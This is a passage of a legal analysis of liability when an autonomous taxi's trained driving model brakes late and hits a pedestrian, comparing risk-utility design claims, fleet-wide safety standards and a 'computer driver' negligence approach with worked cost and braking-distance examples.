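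P could also argue that D should have narrowed the operational design domain by keeping the taxis off certain roads at dusk or making them drive more slowly there. Software can enforce such a limit, but enforcing it can create a danger. Reed describes a test drive in which a Cadillac's driver-assistance system disengaged on a highway because the car had reached a stretch missing from its map, and the car slowed abruptly to about 30 mph. The narrower domain would also make dusk more dangerous if passengers switched to human drivers who would hit twelve pedestrians where the taxis would hit ten. To prove this alternative safer, P needs figures for the replacement traffic as well as for the taxis.

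Monitoring the supervisor is cheap, and its feasibility is hard to dispute. Marchant and Bazzi cite research showing that people grow complacent when they watch over a system that rarely fails, and they note that supervision gets harder as the system improves. D cannot rely only on having told supervisors to stay alert, because under the Restatement a warning is no substitute for a safer design that the maker could reasonably have adopted. But P has a lot to prove: that the supervisor was looking away, that a camera would have detected this, that the alert would have come early enough, and that an attentive person would have braked before the model did. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* pleaded this kind of monitoring against Tesla, along with a limit on where Autopilot would work and broader automatic braking.

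Courts have generally refused to treat withholding a product (here, not releasing the model) as an alternative design. Twerski and Henderson distinguish between asking whether a maker could have built a safer version of its product and asking whether the whole category of product does more harm than good. They say American courts have never imposed liability on the second basis. New Jersey's statute makes a narrow exception for products that are egregiously unsafe and have little or no usefulness, but a working taxi is too useful to qualify. Anyone who argues that a Level 2 car is defective because it is not a Level 4 car faces the same obstacle.

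P can avoid this problem by proposing a more specific alternative. D's previous release had driven on real roads and had a record. If the old model would have stopped for P, P can argue that D should have kept it until the new one had passed a dusk test. Courts are used to comparing two versions of the same product in this way.

### Whether the retraining was worth it

Suppose P settles on retraining as the alternative. As before, O's fleet brakes late for ten pedestrians a year, and each crash costs $1 million. Retraining costs D $2 million and prevents all ten. The retrained model also brakes needlessly more often, and some of those stops cause collisions that cost $100,000 each. The result over one year depends on how many:

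| | 30 extra collisions | 80 extra collisions | 90 extra collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Extra collisions | $3 million | $8 million | $9 million |
| Total burden | $5 million | $10 million | $11 million |
| Harm prevented | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Net result | gain of $5 million | zero | loss of $1 million |

If the retrained model causes 30 extra collisions, the burden is half the harm prevented, and P has a strong case that the original model was defective. If it causes 90, it does $1 million more harm than it prevents, and a jury that follows the Hand formula should find for D. P's own crash is the same in both cases, with the same log and the same injury, and the retrained model would have stopped in time.

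The result also depends on the period the jury considers. D pays for retraining once, but the crashes recur every year. Even with 90 extra collisions, the new model saves $1 million a year before counting the cost of retraining, so it breaks even after two years and is $1 million ahead after three. A developer that replaces its model every few months can fairly argue that no version stays in use that long. P can answer that the lesson from the dusk recordings carries over to later versions. Neither Hand nor the Restatement settles how long a period the jury should use.

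Suppose the retrained model makes 30,000 more needless stops a year across the fleet. That means 30 extra collisions if one stop in a thousand ends in a collision, and 90 if three in a thousand do. D can count the needless stops by running both models on its recorded driving. It cannot count the collisions that way, because they depend on how closely other people follow the taxi and how fast they react. D therefore has to build an assumption about those drivers into its simulator, and a small change in that assumption is enough to reverse the verdict.

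P sees one crash and has neither model. P may learn of other collisions involving a released version from the crash reports that companies file with NHTSA, but not what an unreleased version would have done. The burden of proof is therefore a serious disadvantage, and states differ on who bears it. In most states, P must prove that the alternative was reasonable. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff can instead show that the design caused the injury, and the maker then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If the answer is known only to lie between 30 and 90, P should win in California and could well lose elsewhere.

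The defense is already familiar in court. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla's appeal in *Benavides*, business groups argue that automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane would have made the car brake for phantom threats and risk being hit from behind. This is plausible, but it is advocacy, and the brief supports it with a newspaper article about drivers' complaints. It gives no collision rate. A court that accepts the argument without one is accepting only that the alternative design carries some risk of its own, as in the second row of the table above.

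### Hindsight

Developers can fairly complain that this comparison looks different after an accident. Marchant and Lindor (2012), in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System*, predicted that manufacturers would almost always lose when a jury compares two slightly different versions of a driving system. The jury weighs one modest improvement against a serious injury. Before the accident, the engineers had an almost endless list of such improvements and did not know which one would matter. If D had 500 candidate fixes at $2 million each, making them all would have cost $1 billion.

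The jury must use the probability of the accident as it stood before the accident happened. Jurors may not do this well, and D's own testing record is a better protection against hindsight. If D's testers had flagged late braking at dusk before the release, D cannot say that dusk stands out among the 500 items only in hindsight. If they had tested dusk thoroughly and found nothing, the record helps D. Marchant and Lindor also concede in a footnote that the defense is much stronger where the maker could not easily have foreseen the problem and the safer design involved an inherent trade-off. The retraining case meets at least the second condition.

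Plaintiffs may be able to establish foreseeability even when no engineer would have predicted the specific error. Marchant and Bazzi imagine a car that runs a red light because it mistakes a green balloon for a green signal. They expect a jury to hold the maker responsible for releasing a product it knew might behave dangerously in unanticipated situations. This is a very broad reading of "foreseeable", since every developer of a trained model knows that about its product. P does not need such a broad reading, because people crossing at dusk are an ordinary hazard of city driving.

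Looking only at the plaintiff's own accident can even hurt the plaintiff. P's crash cost $1 million and the retraining cost $2 million, so the fix cost more than preventing that crash alone would have saved. P therefore has to introduce evidence of the other nine crashes. Courts admit evidence of other accidents if they are substantially similar, which is easier to show here because every taxi was running the same trained parameters. P's expert can replay all ten logs and look for the same delay.

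### The later model as evidence

D's retrained model looks like perfect proof that a better design was possible. Two sets of rules limit its use.

Florida's state-of-the-art statute, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce relies on in its brief, requires courts to judge a design by the scientific and technical knowledge at the time of manufacture, not at the time of the injury. The court in *Branham* likewise refused to let later products set the standard for an earlier one. P therefore needs to know what changed between the two models. If D used the same architecture and training method and merely added dusk recordings, it could have done so before the first release, and the later date of the retraining doesn't matter. If the improvement depended on a technique that nobody had invented yet, the retrained model is not evidence of what D should have done. It is also unclear which date counts when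 the car and its software are from different years. P will say that D manufactured the release when it finished training it.

Under the subsequent-repair rule, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff cannot use a measure taken after an injury to prove negligence or a defect in a product's design. The rule protects people who make repairs, since a company might otherwise hesitate to fix something if the repair could be used against it. A court may admit evidence of the repair for other purposes, including to prove that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes it. State rules vary. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), for example, the California Supreme Court held that the state's version did not apply to strict liability claims.

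In federal court, then, D's best move is to concede that retraining was feasible and keep the retrained model out of the trial. This will be difficult because D's main defense is that the retrained model brakes needlessly, and D can hardly prove that without discussing the model. Once it does, P will ask the judge to let it respond with the rest of the test results. If D has put the retrained model on the road, P will also want to ask why it did so if that model was worse. D may have a decent answer, such as pressure from a regulator, but it would rather not give it in front of a jury.

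The repair rule is harder to justify for software that changes constantly, because a developer that ships a new model every month will retrain whether or not a court hears about it. But a developer choosing which failures to fix first might well avoid the ones in litigation, which is what the rule is supposed to prevent. Marchant and Bazzi add that an update can cause unexpected problems of its own, which is a reason to give a developer some time to confirm a fault before releasing a fix.

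P has two ways around the rule. The rule covers only measures taken after the injury, so it does not exclude a retrained model that was already on D's servers before the crash. Several federal appeals courts have also read the rule to cover the repair but not the investigation that led to it. D's replay of the crash, which showed that the model braked a second late, may therefore be admissible even if the retrained model is not.

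### Getting the evidence and paying for it

P needs much more than the log. To estimate side effects, an expert needs both models, a large sample of ordinary driving, the simulator and the assumptions built into it. D will claim, with some justification, that all of these are trade secrets.

To deal with this, a judge can order disclosure under a confidentiality order, and the federal discovery rules let a party test things in the other side's possession as well as inspect them. P's expert could write the test, and D's engineers could run it on D's machines while the expert watches. If D relies on a simulation at trial, P can insist on varying the assumptions, including the one about the drivers behind. Marchant and Bazzi expect data from automated vehicles to be a rich source of evidence for plaintiffs' experts, and it probably is, compared with the skid marks and conflicting witnesses of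 an ordinary crash.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that the general principles of tort law are ready for AI and that new statutes tend to do harm. The content of the risk-utility test partly supports this view, because the Hand formula applies to a retrained model without any change. But the formula's inputs are hard to prove. The European rule that presumes a defect when a company fails to disclose relevant evidence directly addresses this difficulty, and creating that rule took legislation.

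Even with full access, P has to pay experts. Suppose P wins $1 million, the jury deducts 20 percent because P crossed against the light, the lawyer takes a third of the remaining $800,000, and the experts cost $400,000. P keeps about $133,000. Nobody would bring the same case over an injury worth $100,000. Marchant and Bazzi similarly think lawyers will mine a car's data only when the injury is serious or fatal.

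This gives D a financial reason to install the retrained model even in the version of the case where that model does more harm. The ten pedestrians can afford to sue, and the people in the 90 smaller collisions mostly can't. Many of those people will also have trouble blaming the taxi, because the driver behind is usually assumed to be at fault in a rear-end collision. D therefore hears from lawyers about late braking but seldom about needless braking. Passengers' dislike of being jolted gives D a reason to avoid needless braking, but it would be a coincidence if the two incentives together produced the right amount of braking.

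### One crash or all of them

Many of these disputes involve what Lemann (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles, Technological Progress, and the Scope Problem in Products Liability*, calls the scope problem. A court can judge a design by how it performed in the kind of crash that injured the plaintiff, or by how it performs overall. If the jury considers only crashes involving pedestrians at dusk, retraining prevents $10 million of harm for $2 million, so the original model is defective however many rear-end collisions the retrained model causes. If the jury considers all driving, whether the original model is defective depends on the figures in the table.

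In the best-known American example, General Motors mounted the fuel tanks of its C/K pickups on the side, outside the frame, and people burned to death after side impacts. GM argued that rear-mounted tanks would have caused more fires in rear impacts, and that its trucks' rate of fire deaths across all crashes was no higher than other vehicles'. Marchant and Lindor report that juries were largely unpersuaded. In *General Motors v. Moseley*, the jury awarded $101 million in punitive damages.

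This is weaker evidence than it first appears. An appeals court overturned the *Moseley* verdict in 1994 and ordered a new trial. Besides the side and the rear, GM could have put the tank inside the frame, as it did when it redesigned the truck for 1988. A jury could therefore accept that overall safety is what counts and still conclude that GM had a better option. The case shows that jurors concentrate on the crash in front of them, but not that the law requires them to.

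The Restatement's comments seem to favor the wider view, at least when the jury is evaluating the alternative. According to FindLaw, the jury must consider the alternative's overall safety, not just its performance in the plaintiff's accident, so P could not ignore the rear-end collisions. The wider view is manageable for a fuel tank, since engineers can list the directions from which another car might hit it. It is harder to apply to a trained model, because retraining can change the model's behavior in situations unrelated to dusk or pedestrians. "Overall" safety then means safety in whatever situations D included in its test set.

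Lemann's own argument concerns a wider comparison, between automated vehicles and the human-driven cars they replace. Courts have generally refused to condemn older cars merely because they lack the newest safety features, or to excuse newer cars merely because they are safer in aggregate. Lemann agrees with both positions and thinks the relative safety of automated vehicles should not affect whether their makers are liable for a crash. He accepts that this sometimes produces inefficient results, because he sees product liability as redress for people wronged by a defective product.

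Defendants have good reason to want the comparison anyway. Marchant and Lindor describe a case against Honda over an all-terrain vehicle in which the jury heard how the vehicle's risks compared with those of other recreational activities. The plaintiffs won but appealed, unsuccessfully, to challenge that evidence, presumably because they thought it had greatly reduced their award.

Suppose O's taxis hit half as many pedestrians as human drivers would. A jury could not tell from that record whether D should have retrained the model, though Mark Geistfeld, a law professor who would make aggregate safety data central to design claims, would give it great weight. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers may still be missing a $5 million fix that would prevent $10 million of injuries. Lemann's view of redress raises a harder problem for D because it casts doubt on the subtraction in the table. The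 people in the rear-end collisions are not the people the taxis ran over, and P may not see why sparing them should count against P's claim. Under section 2(b) it does count, because an alternative that makes the product more dangerous overall is not reasonable.

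## Judging the whole fleet by its safety record

P's design claim has so far depended on comparing two versions of D's model, which requires experts, a simulator and a guess about how closely other drivers follow a taxi. In 2017 Mark Geistfeld of New York University proposed a simpler test, in which a court would look at how safely the whole fleet drives. If D's premarket testing showed that the fleet was at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles, D would have met its design duty, and P could not win by pointing to a better version.

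### One driver for every car

Geistfeld begins by noting that human drivers differ from one another, so a court has to examine what a particular driver did on a particular occasion. In an automated fleet, a single operating system (Geistfeld's term for the driving software) controls how every car drives. The system is in effect one driver with an enormous driving record, of which any single crash is a tiny sample.

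He then sets aside crashes caused by a malfunction. If the brakes fail, or if a programming error or a hacker makes the software malfunction, the manufacturer is strictly liable, with a caveat for hacking. The remaining crashes involve a fully functioning system. No driving system can avoid every crash, so one crash doesn't show that the design was bad. The manufacturer designed a way of driving, and the best evidence about it is how often it ends in a crash across all the cars that use it. The court should therefore rely on the fleet's data, whatever the circumstances of the particular crash.

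*Where Tech Meets Tort* (Pankey 2023) surveys Geistfeld's proposal. Geistfeld expects testing, software updates and warnings together to satisfy both the risk-utility test and the consumer-expectations test. He wants NHTSA, not the courts, to decide how many miles and what road conditions make the testing adequate. He thinks differences between state laws leave manufacturers unsure of their liability and slow a technology that would save lives. In most states, a manufacturer that complied with the federal rule would also satisfy its tort duty, and in the others the rule would override the tort claim.

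The factor of two is a safety margin that no tort rule requires. A margin makes sense because the average human record includes crashes by people who were drunk, speeding or looking at their phones, and tort law does not accept their driving as reasonable care. In *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, attributes 28 percent of American road deaths to alcohol or other impairment, 26 percent to speed, 9 percent to distraction and 2 percent to drowsiness. These categories overlap, so eliminating them all would prevent between 28 and 65 percent of deaths. A fleet twice as safe as the average is therefore very roughly as safe as sober, attentive drivers who keep to the speed limit. Geistfeld does not make this calculation, but it suggests that his factor is sensible.

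The manufacturer would still have a duty to warn, since a fleet that is twice as safe still has crashes. According to Pankey, the warning would have to disclose the risk that a fully functioning system will crash, as well as limits such as roads or weather the car can't handle. Geistfeld would also have the manufacturer tell buyers the annual insurance premium for the vehicle. Since every car in the fleet drives the same way, an insurer can price the fleet as a whole, and the premium expresses its risk as a number buyers understand.

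None of this helps P, a bystander who bought nothing and read no warning. But under Geistfeld's approach, a manufacturer that fails to treat bystanders and customers equally when it designs the car is liable to bystanders for ordinary negligence, however good its fleet's average safety record is.

The weakest part of the scheme for trained systems is the distinction between a malfunction and normal operation. P will argue that late braking at dusk is a programming error, so D is strictly liable. D will argue that nobody programmed the late braking and that the model ran exactly as trained. D's reading seems closer to what Geistfeld meant, since otherwise every learned mistake would count as a malfunction and the fleet data would never matter.

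### How many miles it takes

To show that a fleet is twice as safe, a manufacturer first has to choose a measure of safety. Deaths are the obvious measure, but they are so rare that it takes a very long time to record enough of them for a comparison.

Suppose a fleet has driven N miles without a death. If its true rate is r deaths per mile, it should expect rN deaths, and the probability of seeing none is e^(−rN). That probability falls to 5 percent when rN is about 3. With 95 percent confidence, then:

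r < 3/N

NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the American rate for 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. Half of that is 0.55, so N has to be about 545 million miles. A single death raises the bound from 3/N to about 4.74/N, and the required mileage rises with it:

| Claim to establish | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
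|---|---|---|---|
| As safe as human drivers | 1.10 | 273 million | 431 million |
| Twice as safe | 0.55 | 545 million | 863 million |
| Ten times as safe | 0.11 | 2.7 billion | 4.3 billion |

The requirement also grows as human drivers improve. At the 2024 rate of 1.19, a manufacturer would have needed only 504 million miles.

A test that allows no deaths also fails many safe fleets. A fleet exactly twice as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 545 million miles, so it has a 5 percent chance of passing. Even a fleet ten times as safe would fail about 45 percent of the time.

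No company could drive that far before putting a product on the market. Waymo did not reach 271.3 million driverless miles, about half that distance, until June 2026, and it changed its software repeatedly along the way. Test miles with a supervisor on board are easier to get, but their crash rate depends on the supervisor as well as the model. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Chen and Shladover found that supervised test cars in San Francisco crashed about as often as human drivers did. That result reveals little about how the same software would drive alone.

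Injury crashes show how safe a fleet is much sooner than deaths do. The United States has roughly one road death per 91 million miles, whereas the human benchmark for Waymo's cities is one injury crash per 265,000 miles. Waymo reported in June 2026 that 5.4 million miles in Atlanta had been enough to show statistically significant reductions of 86 percent in injury crashes and 94 percent in crashes that set off an airbag. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries. A record of no such crashes would prove very little, because a fleet no better than human drivers would have a 30 percent chance of having none.

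Insurance claims are common enough to be useful early, and they include crashes that nobody reported to the police. Liability claims have the further advantage of focusing on crashes for which someone blames the insured vehicle, but injury claims can arrive long after the crash.

### What the records show so far

Waymo's researchers wrote the main peer-reviewed studies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes the earlier one, by Kusano and colleagues, which covered 7.1 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 80 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes per mile than human benchmarks. The follow-up covered 56.7 million miles and sorted crashes into 11 types. Waymo found 92 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 96 percent fewer at intersections.

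Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a data page that applies the same methods, now runs to June 2026 and 271.3 million miles. Its figures imply roughly these totals:

| Crashes, whoever was at fault | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, front-to-rear collision | 169 | 88 | 48% |

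The human figures come from police records and traffic counts for the same counties. They cover passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are never reported to the police. It makes no such correction for serious injuries, which probably makes Waymo look worse by comparison.

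Waymo has an interest in the result, but it takes its crash counts from reports it must file with NHTSA, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. The choice of benchmark matters more, because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a careless choice of city could more than triple the baseline. Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 is still 66 percent below the Phoenix figure. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, because the traffic counts are annual averages. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

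Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, and Waymo studied liability claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), property-damage claims were 88 percent lower than for the overall driving population, and bodily-injury claims were 92 percent lower. The reductions were still 86 and 90 percent when compared with human drivers in the latest generation of cars, many of which have features such as automatic braking, so Waymo's advantage does not come mainly from newer cars.

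These results are well above Geistfeld's factor of two, at least for injuries, but they do not meet every proposed threshold. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* describes a standard from Families for Safe Streets, an advocacy group founded by people whose relatives died or were seriously injured in traffic. The group wants automated vehicles to be at least ten times safer than human drivers before full-scale commercial deployment. An 82 percent reduction makes Waymo between five and six times safer on injuries. For serious injuries and deaths, the ratio is about 19, but it is based on only three crashes, and the lower end of the 95 percent interval is between six and seven.

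Another developer also cannot rely on Waymo's record. Chen and Shladover found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, while those of Cruise, a competitor, crashed significantly more often. Outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for operators that don't publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage but cannot show whether a fleet crashes more or less often than human drivers.

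Waymo says the comparison is not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable, and that it makes that judgment separately, before each release. A defense lawyer who relied on the 95 percent figure to show that the cars are reasonably safe would have to explain this statement.

### The case against the average

The fullest criticism of this approach is *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), by Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami. They agree that an automated fleet needs to do less harm overall than human drivers, but they say this is not sufficient.

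One of their objections is that "safer than a human driver" doesn't specify a baseline. It could mean safer than a teenager in an old car on an icy country road, or safer than a sober 50-year-old in a new car on a dry street. In Pennsylvania, the most dangerous class of road has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest. A manufacturer's cars could therefore appear twice as safe just because they drive on safer roads.

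New safety equipment can also hide bad driving software. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet with 10 percent fewer deaths than average, entirely because of automatic emergency braking. Each car is more dangerous with the computer driving than it would be with the same brakes and a person driving, but comparing the fleet with older cars conceals this. They call this effect a risk subsidy. They also cite Noah Goodall's analysis of a driver-assistance feature, which estimated an 11 percent higher crash rate with the feature on than with it off.

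The Swiss Re comparison with new cars partly answers this for Waymo, and Koopman and Widen accept that a very large safety margin would make small mismatches in the baseline unimportant. Walker Smith and Wansley (2026), in *Regulating Robotaxis*, count newer vehicles among the benefits of robotaxis, since the average American car is more than 12 years old. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis can reasonably count that benefit, but a court deciding whether D designed its model properly should not, because D's model didn't make the car new.

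Koopman and Widen's second concern is harm that moves from one group to another. If total deaths fell by half but everyone hurt was a child getting on or off a school bus, few people would call the fleet acceptable. Koopman and Widen also quote Goodall's less extreme example, a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians.

Waymo's results by type of road user are good evidence against the objection. Injury crashes fell by 93 percent for pedestrians, 86 percent for cyclists and 82 percent for motorcyclists, so these groups seem to have gained along with everyone else. But the results cover only Waymo and only groups that appear in the crash reports, so they don't show whether wheelchair users or road workers have gained. Geistfeld's duty to treat customers and bystanders equally also addresses part of the problem, but it doesn't cover differences between groups of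 bystanders.

The third objection is that a good safety record does not excuse negligence in an individual crash. A person with a spotless record who runs a red light and kills somebody is still liable, and Koopman and Widen argue that even having saved 1,000 lives would not change that. They would treat a computer driver the same way and ask whether its conduct would have been negligent in a human driver.

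Geistfeld can answer that the comparison misses what is new about software. A person who runs a red light could have chosen to stop, but a model may miss one because of a way of driving that avoids far more crashes than it causes, and perhaps every version of the model would make some errors of this kind. This answer is strong when the developer cannot remove the error without causing worse ones elsewhere, but much weaker when the developer could have fixed it easily. The fleet's average safety record does not distinguish between these two situations.

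Others defend judging the fleet by its average on public health grounds. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a surgeon who compares automated vehicles to a drug trial that researchers stop early because the treatment works too well to withhold. The surgeon argues that the technology must expand quickly because more than 39,000 Americans die on the roads in a year. This is a good argument for allowing the taxis, but it doesn't mean their makers should owe nothing to the people the taxis hit, unless paying those people would slow the expansion substantially. Geistfeld thinks uncertainty about liability does slow it. But if a fleet causes 82 percent fewer injuries than human drivers, its maker should have far fewer claims to pay than those drivers' insurers do.

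Koopman and Widen also worry about failures that hit many cars at once, such as a bad update or a power cut that disables traffic signals. Cars with the same parameters could all fail together, and a fleet's past record gives little warning of this. At the time, robotaxi companies had driven perhaps one to three million miles each, and Koopman and Widen thought it might take a hundred times as many to learn much about deaths. Waymo has now driven that far, which makes its injury record much harder to dismiss, but a good record under old software still can't rule out a bad update.

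### What the averages do to P's claim

Suppose human drivers covering the same miles as O's fleet would cause 200 injury crashes a year, including 12 with pedestrians at dusk. O's taxis cause 90, including the ten late-braking crashes, one of which was P's. The fleet is then more than twice as safe as human drivers, and if D's premarket tests showed the same pattern, D has met its design duty under Geistfeld's standard. P and the other nine pedestrians lose their design claims, and the standard doesn't require anyone to pay for a simulator.

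The drawback of this simplicity is that D no longer has to make worthwhile repairs, such as the retraining that would prevent $10 million of harm for a total burden of $5 million, including 30 extra collisions. Geistfeld's standard requires only that the fleet be above a threshold, and it already is with the original model. His proposed rule requiring safety updates after sale might still force D to act, depending on how NHTSA wrote it.

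The threshold can even discourage retraining. If each of the 30 extra collisions causes a minor injury, retraining removes ten injury crashes and adds 30, so the fleet's total rises from 90 to 110. The fleet is then less than twice as safe as human drivers and fails the test, although the harm it causes has fallen by $7 million. This happens because a simple count treats a crash that causes a sore neck the same as one in which a pedestrian is run over. NHTSA could avoid this by weighting crashes by severity, but it would then have to decide how much more a serious injury should count than a minor one.

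A fleet can also be safer on average while one group is worse off. If a different release doubled the dusk crashes from ten to 20 and changed nothing else, the total would be 100 crashes, and the fleet would still be exactly twice as safe as human drivers. But pedestrians at dusk would be in more danger from the taxis than from human drivers. Koopman and Widen would object to that release whatever its total. The scope problem that Lemann described works in D's favor here, because P's kind of crash matters less when a court considers a wider set of crashes.

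P could still lose under Koopman and Widen's approach. They would disregard the fleet's average and apply a reasonable driver standard, asking whether a human driver who braked that late would have been careless. The driver may not have been careless if the person hit had crossed against the light at dusk. P could then lose because the system drove as well as an ordinary human, even though D had a better model available.

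P's best argument under Geistfeld's own scheme is that D breached its duty to treat bystanders and customers equally. P's lawyer would ask why D's engineers set the penalty for late braking where they did. If their emails show that they tolerated late braking because passengers disliked being jolted, they put customers' comfort ahead of pedestrians' safety, and P has a negligence claim that the fleet's average safety record cannot defeat. If they were trying to prevent rear-end collisions, D has a much better answer, because the people in the cars behind are bystanders too.

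## Judging the machine as a driver

Some scholars want courts to judge a driving system as they would a human driver. If a human taxi driver had hit P, the court would look at the speed, the light, the distance and when the driver braked, and decide whether a careful person would have done better. It would not ask how the driver had learned to drive. Under the same approach, P would have to show that the taxi drove badly, but not why, so D's training data, penalty weights and other models would mostly be irrelevant.

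*The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) proposed judging the machine as a driver, largely to help manufacturers of safe machines. *Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) proposed something similar to give victims a claim they could afford to bring. The proposals rest on opposite views of how harsh product liability is today.

### Abbott's three cranes

Abbott compares three accidents with a construction crane. In one, a human operator misjudges the drop-off point and drops a steel frame on a passerby. In another, the crane tips over in normal use. In the third, an unmanned crane run by a computer drops its frame in the wrong place. Current law treats the unmanned crane as a defective product, like the one that tipped over. Abbott thinks the accident is more like the human operator's, because the computer was doing the operator's job and made the same kind of mistake. He would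 therefore have courts judge the computer under negligence, the standard that applies to the operator.

Abbott's reason is that a company that replaces a driver with a computer becomes strictly liable for accidents instead of liable only for negligence, which makes the computer more expensive even when it is safer. Suppose a person and a computer each drive 10 billion miles. The person causes one death per 100 million miles and the computer one per billion, so together they cause 110 deaths. Making the computer ten times safer lowers the total only to 101, but replacing the person with a second copy of the original computer lowers it to 20. Abbott would accept a weaker incentive to improve the machines in return for getting them onto the road sooner.

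The arithmetic shows that replacing drivers is valuable, but it doesn't show that liability prevents this. Waymo has driven more than 270 million driverless miles under the existing rules.

Under Abbott's proposal, a supplier gets the negligence standard only after proving that its system is safer on average than a person. If the supplier predicted one death per 200 million miles and plaintiffs show that the actual rate is one per 50 million, strict liability applies again. O's fleet would probably qualify. Geistfeld would let the fleet's safety record defeat P's design claim, but Abbott uses it only to choose the liability standard. The court would then examine what the taxi did to P, and the supplier would pay for any negligence because a computer has no assets.

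Abbott would also reverse the comparison, so that courts judge human drivers against automated cars once those cars are safer and affordable. He imagines a child running into the road 150 feet ahead of someone driving at 40 mph. If an automated car would have stopped in about 100 feet, the human driver would be liable, even if no human could have stopped in time. A driver who skids on black ice would not be liable if an automated car would have skidded too.

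### The computer driver

*Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) proposes a statute that would create a legal fiction called the computer driver. A victim could claim that the computer driver was negligent, and the manufacturer would pay. The computer driver would be negligent whenever it failed to "imitate or exceed" the care expected of an attentive and unimpaired human in similar circumstances. The manufacturer wouldn't have to prove anything about its fleet's average safety first, and a good average would be no defense.

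Koopman (2023) emphasizes in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* that the comparison is with a reasonable driver, not an average one. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, gives the example of texting at the wheel, which is unreasonable even though average people occasionally do it. A model trained on recordings of ordinary driving may learn rolling stops from human drivers, as Tesla's seems to have done, and a court could find it negligent even though it drives as the average person does.

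Traffic violations are the easiest cases. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a driver who breaks a safety law without an excuse has automatically breached the duty of care. Koopman and Widen describe an automated car that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian in a marked crosswalk while its licensed occupant sleeps in a reclining seat the manufacturer provided. The violation would normally establish breach if a person had been driving, and they want the same rule to apply to the computer driver.

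Product liability would remain available, but mainly for the kinds of claims it usually covers. The legal fiction that the machine is a driver would also preserve the American division of labor, in which the federal government regulates vehicle equipment and the states regulate drivers. For cars that hand control back to a person, Widen and Koopman's *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* adds rules on when that person can be at fault.

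Abbott assumes that a manufacturer would rather face a negligence claim than a product claim. Koopman, in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, thinks that manufacturers prefer product claims, because these are expensive and hard for victims to win, and that the industry tries to channel cases into them. P's trouble with the risk-utility test, including the $400,000 bill for experts, supports Koopman's view, at least in states that require a safer alternative design. Abbott's assumption is more plausible in a state like California, where the manufacturer may have to prove that its design was worth the risk.

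### P's claim, step by step

Suppose P's state has adopted the computer-driver statute. Duty is easy to establish, since every driver owes pedestrians reasonable care. To prove breach, P hires an accident-reconstruction expert, who takes the taxi's speed and P's path from the log and works out what an attentive human would have done.

At 30 mph the taxi covers 44 feet a second, and hard braking on a dry road stops it in about 43 feet. Assume that an attentive driver needs 1.5 seconds to notice P and brake, which is a common working figure. The expert can then compare three reaction times:

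| Braking starts after P steps out | Distance to stop | P is 120 feet ahead | P is 90 feet ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 65 feet | stops in time | stops in time |
| 1.5 seconds (attentive human) | 109 feet | stops in time | hits P at 20 mph |
| 2.5 seconds | 153 feet | hits P at 26 mph | hits P at 30 mph |

The log shows that the taxi braked about a second late. The result depends on whether a careful human would have braked a second sooner, or only D's retrained model would have.

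If the taxi braked a second later than a human would have, it braked after 2.5 seconds. With P 120 feet ahead, a careful driver would have stopped with 11 feet to spare, so P proves both breach and causation. With P 90 feet ahead, a careful driver would also have hit P, but at 20 mph instead of the taxi's 30. D was still negligent, but it will argue that it owes only for the additional injury caused by the higher speed.

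Now suppose the taxi braked after 1.5 seconds, exactly when a careful human would have, and the retrained model would have braked after half a second. If P was 90 feet ahead, the retrained model would have stopped easily, but the taxi hit P at 20 mph. P loses if the taxi is judged as a driver, because it drove as well as the law required. Under the risk-utility test, P could have won by proving that the retraining was worthwhile.

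Where the taxi drove worse than a careful human, the claim is much cheaper to bring because P doesn't need the retrained model, the simulator or an estimate of how closely people follow taxis. If the reconstruction costs $20,000, P keeps about $513,000 after the same deductions as before, instead of $133,000. On an injury worth $100,000, a victim would keep about $33,000, so a lawyer might take the case. This is the main practical argument for the proposal. Koopman and Widen say a fault claim is the more efficient way to deal with "garden-variety" accidents, and most accidents are of that kind.

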